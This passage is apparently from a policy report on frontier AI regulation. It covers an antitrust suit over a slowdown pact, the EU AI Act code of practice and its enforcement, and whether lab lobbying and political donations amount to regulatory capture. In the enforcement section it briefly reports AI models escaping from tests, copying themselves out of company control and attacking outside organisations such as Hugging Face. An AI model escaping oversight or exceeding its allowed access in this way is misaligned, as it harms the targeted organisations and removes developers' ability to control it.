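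The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported that they also do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Their case depends on showing that the companies made a deal. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) found that the plaintiffs built the complaint from public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one.

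On those statements alone, the case looks fairly weak. Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed an opinion, and none of them specified a delay or promised to observe one if the others did. But the suit could discourage the discussions needed for a real agreement, because it shows that executives' public support for one another's ideas can end up as evidence in court.

#### A waiver or guidance

Amodei wanted the government to mediate talks between companies "or at least enable" them through a narrow waiver. The companies later approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration was accusing the companies of trying to protect themselves from competitors. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson had already doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both regulation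 and an antitrust exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

An exemption passed by Congress could protect companies from private lawsuits as well as federal ones. But if it were too broad, companies could use safety talks to delay a product that threatened their profits or to keep out a new competitor. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a "ruse" and argued that companies could hold safety talks without an exemption.

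As a more modest step, the Justice Department and the FTC could issue guidance on which kinds of cooperation they consider lawful and when they would weigh the safety benefits of a pause. By June 2026 they had opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and several respondents asked them to protect joint safety work. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller wrote that existing law left more room for such work than the argument about a waiver suggested.

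Guidance would probably be enough for much of what OpenAI proposed in November 2025, because companies can exchange warnings about a new danger or agree on how to run a test without limiting what they sell. An agreement to wait 90 days would limit what they sell. Even if officials promised not to prosecute, the companies might still face years in court, because guidance does not bind state attorneys general or stop customers from suing.

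Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution, since a company that obeys a legal duty to stop is not conspiring with its competitors. Companies can generally lobby together for such a law without breaking antitrust rules. Congress could legislate Amodei's waiting period itself, or give a regulator the power to set limits, as the draft SAFE AI Act would.

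## The European Union's code of practice: who signed and who refused

The European Union, unlike the US Congress, has passed a law that binds every frontier developer. Since 2 August 2025, its AI Act has placed duties on companies that sell general-purpose AI models in Europe. Three weeks earlier, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published a voluntary code of practice explaining how to meet those duties. OpenAI and Google signed the code less than five months after asking the White House for much lighter rules.

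### How the Act treats general-purpose models

The Commission's guidelines define a general-purpose model as one that can generate language and was trained with more than 10²³ operations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The Act covers any company that puts such a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The model's developer must document it, have a policy for obeying European copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

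More duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risk specific to the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A data centre with 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips could perform that many operations in about ten days.

The threshold for systemic-risk duties may be too low. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces part of the code with a statement by the independent experts who led the drafting. The experts wrote that part assuming that 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise it or give developers a quick way to contest the presumption of systemic risk. OpenAI and Anthropic would be covered either way, so a higher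 threshold would most help smaller developers and the officials who have to read the reports.

### What the code adds, and what signing gives a company

The code has three chapters. The transparency chapter provides a standard form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter sets out practical steps for a copyright policy. The safety and security chapter is much longer and is relevant only to developers of models with systemic risk.

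A signatory can show that it complies with the AI Act by following the code. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises that signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

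Signing the code does not make a company immune from enforcement. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" and creating no presumption that a signatory obeys the law. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, can still find that a signatory followed the code inadequately or broke the Act despite following it.

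### The safety duties

A signatory first writes a safety framework. For each serious risk, it normally defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached, and estimates when one of its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far. It sends the AI Office the full framework within five business days of confirming it. Every update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why. These requirements would have prevented the unannounced file replacements that Zhu found, although a company could still describe a weakened commitment in flattering terms.

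Before releasing a model, the company assesses the risks and decides whether they are acceptable, with a margin for error. If they are not, it cannot continue developing the model, release it or use it until it has reduced the risks. The company sets its own standard of acceptable risk, as it would have under Anthropic's American proposal, but must justify it to a regulator.

It also has to use methods that are at least "state-of-the-art", which could limit how vague a company can be. Suppose Larkfield AI, the invented developer, promised outside testing "as appropriate" and stopped after four days. If its rivals routinely tested for three weeks, Larkfield would struggle to call its own testing state of the art.

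The company sends the results to the AI Office in a model report, normally by the day of release. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can judge the answers themselves. It also describes how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models in that work, which should give regulators some warning if AI is taking over AI research.

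Under the code, a company must use outside evaluators before releasing a model or show that it met one of two exceptions. After release, it normally gives independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, and it can usually delay the evaluators' publications by no more than 30 business days. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended similar protection for researchers in California.

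Companies must report serious incidents to the AI Office within a deadline that depends on the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of the company's control
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights

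The deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. A cyberattack by a model counts even if nobody is hurt, which avoids the gap in California's definition. OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act about the Hugging Face attack, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

Anthropic published its American transparency proposal on 7 July 2025, three days before the Commission released the code. The table compares them.

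| Subject | Anthropic's American proposal | The European code |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published, with redactions | Full text to the AI Office, published summary where necessary |
| Unacceptable risk | Company may still release the model | Company may not proceed until it has reduced the risk |
| Outside evaluation | Not required | Required before release, with two exceptions |
| Serious incidents | No duty to report | Report within 2 to 15 days |
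| Changes to the framework | Keep old versions for five years | Explain how and why each update was made |
| Maximum penalty | No amount proposed | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, under the Act |

The code goes beyond Anthropic's request on nearly every point, although that request was the most demanding from any leading American developer that year. It goes much further beyond the voluntary partnership that OpenAI wanted from Washington. The main point on which it falls short of Anthropic's request is publication, because Anthropic wanted the public to see the framework itself, whereas the European public may see only a summary. The European approach makes false claims easier to catch, because officials can compare the full documents, but outsiders depend more on how well those officials do their job.

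### Who signed

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to satisfy the Act's transparency and copyright rules by other means. Meta refused to sign. Nvidia and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu are also missing from the list.

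Meta objected that the rules stifle innovation, according to CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect*. This makes more sense as a reason to refuse the code if Meta meant the code's level of detail rather than the Act, which applies to Meta whether or not it signs. A company might reasonably think that it could assess a model's risks without forecasting when its next model would reach a new tier. By not signing, Meta kept the freedom to make that case, but it has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods are good enough.

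xAI made an unusual choice. It accepted the chapter with the most demanding duties and declined the two that also apply to far less advanced models. Safety testing was apparently not what put it off. The chapters it left out concern what a company discloses about its models and how it deals with copyright, which may be more sensitive commercially.

OpenAI soon cited its decision to sign the code when it asked California to treat signatories as compliant with state rules. Bertuzzi reported that the Trump administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

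The Act requires companies to assess their models whether or not they signed the code, so it binds Meta, which refused, as firmly as OpenAI, which signed. Companies could choose only how to prove that they had complied, and signatories expected more lenient treatment from the regulator. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is better evidence of willingness to accept oversight than signing the code, because the California bill was not yet law and Anthropic could have stayed silent.

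By signing the code, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to outside evaluation, deadlines for reporting incidents and unredacted reports to a regulator. They may have disliked these duties, but accepting them made it harder to argue that similar ones would be unworkable in the United States.

Signing is also a poor predictor of what a company will do. xAI had signed the safety chapter by 1 August 2025, but soon afterwards it broke its own new safety policy by releasing Grok Code Fast 1. Mistral signed the full code, yet METR listed it among the companies that had promised a safety plan in Seoul but not published one. A company can do both, because the code requires a framework only for models with systemic risk and does not require the company to publish the full text.

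### The request for a delay

On 3 July 2025, a week before the code appeared, Mistral's Arthur Mensch and other European business leaders asked the EU to postpone key parts of the AI Act by two years. The Commission kept the rules for general-purpose models on schedule, and Mistral had signed the code by the time they took effect, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Signing was consistent with the request, since Mensch could want a delay and still prefer the easiest way to comply without one.

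The business leaders got more of what they wanted on high-risk AI systems, a separate category defined by what a system is used for rather than how powerful its model is. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of amendments that became law in July 2026. It postponed the main high-risk duties to December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The official reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

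The omnibus brought closer supervision for frontier developers. It made the AI Office solely responsible, with some exceptions, for AI systems developed by the same company as the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The office can therefore examine both a developer's model and the chatbot that the developer builds on it, rather than leaving the chatbot to 27 national authorities.

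A two-year delay to the general-purpose rules would have moved their start to August 2027. The Commission would then have had no duties to enforce when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Companies had duties for a year before the AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The Office can demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, order a company to reduce a risk and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). For a company with €500 million in revenue, the maximum fine is €15 million, many times California's limit of $1 million per violation. For models on the market before August 2025, companies have until 2027 to comply.

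The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that officials wanted to know how developers stop people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. She did not name the companies. The office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Many had published only sketchy summaries of their training data or none, a year after they were first required to publish them.

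On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. This power resembles the blocking power in the American bills of late 2026, although developers in Europe do not need permission to release a model.

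In October the AI Office sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped from tests and broken into outside organisations. Anthropic's model had reached three of them. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office had found the documents volunteered by both companies to be insufficient. The companies chose what to disclose publicly, but they must by law supply what the Commission formally requests, and it can eventually fine a company that does not reply.

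By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said officials had so far only requested information and were still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had not announced a fine or recalled a model.

The AI Office may also lack the staff to handle many such cases. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted the office to have 100 people in its safety unit and to hire faster at higher pay. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a later report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

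The Act may not cover the incidents because it exempts research, and the models escaped while the companies were testing them. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the Act covers such research. This is awkward for OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the code and so committed to managing risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release. Since a voluntary code cannot extend the Act, breaking that commitment may not be enough for a fine. If the exemption does cover these tests, the AI Office will have much less power over what companies do inside their laboratories than over the models they release.

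## Do the calls serve the companies that make them?

The European Commission can demand documents from OpenAI and Anthropic whatever their reasons for signing the code. American politicians, however, had to decide how far to trust companies that were asking to be regulated, so they argued about the companies' motives as well as their proposals. Some critics accused the companies, especially Anthropic, of seeking rules that would hurt competitors. Others thought the companies' warnings changed nothing, because the companies kept racing while issuing them.

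### What regulatory capture would look like

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation because they can shape it to suit themselves. Suppose a safety rule costs every AI developer $5 million a year. Larkfield AI, the invented company with $400 million in revenue, could easily afford it. Tern Labs, with $12 million, might have to close, which would leave Larkfield with one fewer potential competitor.

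Larkfield might also sincerely believe in the rule. Another economist, Bruce Yandle, observed in the 1980s that Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons while bootleggers supported them for profit. A company that warns about AI could have both motives, so evidence that it is sincere does not refute the charge of capture. The rule it supports may still be good even if the company is acting out of self-interest.

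A company's conduct is easier to check than its motives. If it calls for regulation out of self-interest, the rules it asks for should burden its rivals more than itself, any size threshold should shield it from the heaviest duties, and its support should fade once legislators write a rule that binds it.

Capture can also leave an industry with too little regulation. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 17 experts on AI policy, who worried mainly that industry influence would produce no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen of them mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems officials pay attention to. On this broader view, a company may be capturing policy as much when it blocks a law as when it asks for one.

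### The charge against Anthropic

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the best-known accusation. Anthropic's Jack Clark had described AI in a post on X as a "real and mysterious creature" (Nextgov, *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies*). Sacks replied on 14 October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

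His White House colleague Sriram Krishnan accused safety groups of using their influence in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Krishnan called these groups an "AI safety industrial complex".

Jensen Huang of Nvidia had made a more personal version of the charge in Paris that June. He was answering a question about Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years (Nolan 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*). He said Amodei believed that AI was "so scary that only they should do it", so expensive that nobody else should do it, and so powerful that everyone would lose their jobs. He added, "Don't do it in a dark room and tell me it's safe", arguing that developers who wanted AI to be safe should work in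 the open.

Defenders of open models share Huang's suspicion. They fear that talk of catastrophe will lead governments to restrict open models, leaving AI to a few companies that sell access to their own. Yann LeCun, who made the remark about senators "being played", is one of these defenders.

#### What Anthropic said in reply

An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that Amodei had "never claimed that 'only Anthropic' can build safe and powerful AI". Amodei had asked for a national transparency standard that would apply to Anthropic too. The denial is fair on that narrow point, since Huang quoted nothing in which Amodei asked for a monopoly. A transparency standard would also bring some of the openness Huang said he wanted, though he may have meant open models rather than published test results. Huang had a considerable interest in the matter himself, because Amodei was campaigning to restrict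 Nvidia's chip sales.

Amodei answered Sacks a week after the October post. *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) listed examples of Anthropic's agreement with the administration, including a $200 million defence contract and the company's praise for the AI Action Plan. Amodei pointed to SB 53's exemption for companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He wrote that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers, so "damaging that ecosystem makes no sense for us".

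The exemption is a good answer because Anthropic had asked for rules that would cover it. Its revenue was then running at $7 billion a year, fourteen times the threshold. The argument about customers is weaker because it applies only to start-ups that build products on Claude. A company could sensibly want more of those and fewer start-ups that train competing models.

Sacks had complained about state regulation in general, and SB 53's exemption does not address that complaint. Anthropic helped preserve other state laws by opposing the ten-year moratorium, including Colorado's, which affected many businesses unconnected to frontier models. But dozens of attorneys general and many Republican governors also opposed the moratorium, so calling Anthropic "principally responsible" for state regulation greatly overstates its role.

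Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist whose firm, Greylock, has invested in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys". Elon Musk, whose own company competes with Anthropic, endorsed Sacks in one word. Neither endorsement helps much, because the charge is about what rules would do, and good people can propose rules that happen to enrich them.

#### The argument in August 2026

Sacks had left his White House post by August 2026 but had not changed his mind. On a podcast Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Sacks noted that Amodei himself had not denied it. Baker's account was second-hand and offers little evidence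 about any actual proposal.

In the exchange that followed, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tried hard to make proposals that slowed frontier companies while giving smaller competitors an advantage. He said that whether regulation led to capture "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". Sacks replied that an AI agency would be like the DMV, the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted long waits for approval and a handicap in the race with China.

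Kahn sided mostly with Amodei. He noted that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though each must obey food safety rules. Large chains probably find compliance easier, which is a mild form of capture, but he thought the public was still better off with the rules. The comparison is imperfect because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model. But that difference also weakens Sacks's case. The cost of chips already keeps nearly all start-ups out of frontier development, so a publication duty would exclude few that could otherwise enter.

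#### Where the charge has more force

Open models are a harder case for Anthropic. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, so letting a regulator withdraw models might in effect ban open frontier models, while Anthropic could still operate under that rule. Sacks wrote that Amodei considered frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks himself considered it "too powerful to centralize". Amodei said he wanted rules that would "leave room for open-weights models" and deal with their particular risks, but he did not explain how a rule could do both. He also argued that open models only partly reduce the concentration of power, because running them still takes a lot of computing power.

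Chip export controls fit the prediction about rivals best. They greatly harm Chinese developers, reduce Nvidia's sales and do Anthropic almost no direct harm. They might also leave more chips for American buyers. Sacks and Huang's talk of fear was mainly about safety rules, where the commercial benefit to Anthropic is much less obvious. Anthropic can point to one sacrifice over China, which was to stop selling its services to Chinese-controlled companies. Amodei said this meant giving up "significant short-term revenue" but did not say how much.

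### The opposite complaint: cheap talk

Other critics think the calls for oversight have too little effect on anyone, including the companies that make them. Aronoff (2026) argues in *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction* that it suits chief executives when the public debates their opinions and moral character instead of how to regulate their companies.

On 18 November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* reported that the signatories objected to Anthropic warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want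 AI to develop faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

The critics have solid evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic loosened its commitments to pause if it could not make a model safe enough, a change the organisers also cited. In November it adopted a much shorter waiting period than the one Amodei recommended for the whole industry. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $65 billion by August, more than seven times the level at the end of 2025. OpenAI has been even less consistent, since Altman reversed his position on licensing.

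Anthropic answers that a company stopping by itself would only let another take the lead. As with Larkfield and Pellam, racing does not prove that a company's calls are insincere. But Anthropic's answer is weak evidence of sincerity, because a company that never intended to slow down would say the same thing.

Better evidence comes from sacrifices a company makes before any law requires them. Anthropic, for example, postponed a training run and limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and still had some of its largest runs on hold in mid-August. These were real sacrifices, though OpenAI's came after an accident, when it had urgent security repairs to make.

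In August, Amodei wrote that "by far the most accurate criticism" of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered on their promises to benefit the world. People who signed the November statement would be unlikely to agree, since wanting to deliver benefits faster is a reason to race.

The same proposal can attract charges of both regulatory capture and empty talk. A law that requires what Anthropic already does would demand little change from Anthropic and more from rivals that are less careful, so Anthropic's support for it is easy to give and can look self-interested. SB 53 was partly a law of this kind. A mandatory wait of the length Amodei recommended would most burden whichever company was ahead, and Anthropic does not yet observe such a wait. Amodei's support for requiring one is therefore stronger evidence of sincerity than his support for publishing safety plans, provided he keeps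 supporting it when Congress has a text to vote on.

### What the lobbying reports show

Meta spent $26.29 million on federal lobbying in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Anthropic and OpenAI each spent about a ninth as much. Bloomberg's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* calculated from the companies' disclosures that OpenAI's spending rose nearly 70% that year and Anthropic's more than 330%.

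The early 2026 figures come from the companies' later disclosures, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of *Financial Times* reporting.

| Company | Federal lobbying in 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million | $7.1 million in the first quarter |
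| Amazon | $17.89 million | $4.4 million in the first quarter |
| Google (Alphabet) | $13.10 million | About $6.5 million in the first half |
| Microsoft | $9.36 million | About $5 million in the first half |
| Nvidia | $4.9 million | Less than Anthropic in the second quarter |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $3.53 million in the first half |
| OpenAI | Nearly $3 million | $2.22 million in the first half |

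Anthropic's lobbying spending has risen sharply. It spent $210,000 in 2023, the year it began lobbying, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. In the second quarter of 2026 it spent more than Nvidia, and Anthropic and OpenAI together spent a record $3.17 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards among the subjects Anthropic's lobbyists raised.

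These totals are weak evidence for either set of critics, because a company would hire more lobbyists as legislation approached whether it wanted regulatory capture, a weaker bill or, sincerely, a strong law. The totals also include lobbying for ordinary business. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) reported that Anthropic hired three lobbying firms around the time it launched a version of Claude for health care, and that one of them mostly represents health care clients.

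Still, the ranking fits poorly with Sacks's account. If the industry mainly wanted to be regulated, its biggest spenders would presumably ask for it, but Meta, the biggest, supported the moratorium. Nvidia's lobbying budget grew to seven times its 2024 level in 2025, when it wanted permission to sell chips to China, which it got in July. Lobbying was probably only one reason, but the sequence fits regulatory capture at least as well as anything Anthropic obtained that year.

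Lobbying spending rose again in the third quarter of 2026, when the industry faced criticism from both parties and possible stricter rules, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Meta again spent the most of the large technology companies, at $5.9 million, Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

### Campaign money

Election spending is better evidence of what donors want, because they have to choose between candidates. A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with the candidates it helps. It must name its donors in filings with the Federal Election Commission.

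#### Leading the Future

In August 2025 a group of technology investors and executives announced a super PAC network called Leading the Future, with more than $100 million pledged. Fortune (2025) reported that the network planned to support politicians of both parties who were friendly to AI companies and oppose those it thought would hold the industry back. It wanted light national rules that would override state laws.

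The filings show that four people had supplied more than 99% of the main committee's money by 31 March 2026. The committee had raised $75.54 million by then, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had given $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, had given $12.5 million each.

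The network announced raising more money than its filings showed. In April it said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, as Axios reported in *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Part of the difference may have gone to Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors, as Citation Needed points out. That group and Leading the Future ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption.

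OpenAI wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on 1 June, that it had never donated to a super PAC and that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity. The filings support this, since they do not list OpenAI as a donor. But Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported that Chris Lehane had advised on setting up the network. The director of Build American AI also told a Transformer reporter that OpenAI was one of his four funders and that "corporate funders all have a say". OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied that the company had given any money. OpenAI said Lehane had been consulted at the start and was no longer involved.

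OpenAI's employees had considerable influence on the company's lobbying and its president's political donations. Seven of them gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that opposes Leading the Future (Fearn, 2026, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*). Staff had also complained about the company's support for an Illinois bill to shield AI developers from liability, and OpenAI dropped its support for the bill and endorsed the stricter SB 315. Brockman later withdrew a further $25 million donation after staff objected (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

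Even Leading the Future softened its position. It endorsed New York's RAISE Act after spending millions of dollars against the act's author, Alex Bores, and Build American AI endorsed the Illinois law after it passed.

#### Meta's and Anthropic's money

Meta set up its own super PAC in California in August 2025 and planned to spend tens of millions of dollars on state candidates who favoured AI, according to Particle News. California was then considering SB 53. Unlike OpenAI, Meta could not attribute the group to an executive acting privately.

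In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit linked to super PACs. In announcing the gift, Anthropic (2026) said the group would work for transparency, chip export controls and rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would oppose preemption unless Congress passed stronger safeguards. Anthropic denied that these policies were "for the benefit of Anthropic as an AI developer", arguing that they would bring companies like it more scrutiny.

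Anthropic donated another $20 million in July, and this time stated that neither donation could be used to influence an election (Anthropic, 2026). Bloomberg, however, had reported the first under the headline *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Even with the restriction, a donation that pays for a group's public education lets the group spend more of its other money on campaigns. Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). As a nonprofit, it has much the same freedom as Build American AI to keep its donors private, and the public knows about Anthropic's donations because Anthropic announced them.

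Individuals at Anthropic did pay for campaigns directly. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave $1 million to the Public First network. Anthropic executives and employees also supplied much of the $3.4 million that one of the network's super PACs raised in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

Anthropic was therefore buying political influence, as its opponents were, and the group it paid promotes almost exactly the policies Anthropic asks for. Whether this amounts to regulatory capture depends on those policies, most of which would bind Anthropic. The sum is also weak evidence that the company is making a sacrifice, because at the revenue Bloomberg reported in August, Anthropic would take in $40 million in less than six hours.

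### What the money bought in 2026

The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, the contests in which parties choose their candidates. Sledge calculated from election filings that $21.3 million of this was spent on one candidate, Alex Bores, who sought a seat in Congress from Manhattan. The table gives some of the main results, drawn from *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) and *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Their counts differ slightly from each other and from Sledge's.

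| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary. Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
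| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost the general election |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts in his primary | Ricketts won |

Leading the Future won its most expensive race but gained very little from it. Lasher later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, so the seat still went to a supporter of regulation. Public First spent nearly twice as much on the same race and lost. After the primary, both networks became more cautious, and by late October only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general elections, according to Sledge.

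In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews attacked her opponent over the industry's support, calling her "Data Center Darline". Voters elsewhere rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on election day. Those votes are clearer evidence of public opinion than the congressional results, because Democrats did well across the country and most Republicans lost regardless of which AI network had backed them. But people may have voted against data centres because of electricity bills or land, so the results do not show what voters think of rules on frontier models.

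Donors had noticed the problem before the election. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter. A spokesman for the investor Ron Conway said Conway regretted giving it money. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, Stan reported. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left when the votes were counted.

### Which predictions hold for which company

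| Company | Would the rules it sought cost rivals more? | Does a threshold shield it? | Did its support fade as binding rules approached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes for chip controls, possibly for open models, hardly at all for start-ups | No | No, although its draft bill of October 2026 would have restrained the regulator |
| OpenAI | Its 2025 plan mainly reduced its own costs | No, but joining a voluntary scheme would have | Yes in 2024 and 2025, then it returned in 2026 |
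| Google | Little sign of this | No | It asked for light rules from the start |
| Meta | No, it opposed rules for everyone | No | It had little support to lose |
| xAI | Little sign of this | No | Musk's position changed several times |

Sacks's description fits Anthropic poorly on the point he stressed most, harm to start-ups. Anthropic's demands also grew as laws arrived, from publication in 2025 to a power to block models in 2026. The main counter-evidence is the leaked draft bill, which relies heavily on the courts. If Anthropic's revised text keeps that feature, the prediction about fading support will look much more plausible.

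The charge of self-interest fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, although Sacks seldom aimed it at OpenAI. OpenAI supported licensing in principle, opposed SB 1047 when it was close to becoming law, asked for relief from state rules in 2025 and backed a liability shield in 2026. It then changed course within a few months. Pressure from employees explains part of this change, and the passage of three state laws may explain more, because it gave OpenAI a reason to make concessions for a federal law that would replace them.

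It is hard to accuse Google of either capture or empty talk about safety in 2025, because it asked for little and did not pretend otherwise. Its lobbying budget has hardly changed. Meta's conduct fits the experts' broader idea of capture, in which an industry uses its influence to keep rules weak, but it would be unfair to accuse the company of empty talk about safety because it said so little on the subject.

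The charge that chief executives don't act on their own calls for restraint fits Musk best. He called for a pause in advanced AI development in 2023 and started xAI the same year. In October 2025 he endorsed Sacks's accusation that Anthropic was fear-mongering, and eleven months later he wrote that Amodei was right about slowing down. In between, xAI sued to overturn Colorado's AI law.
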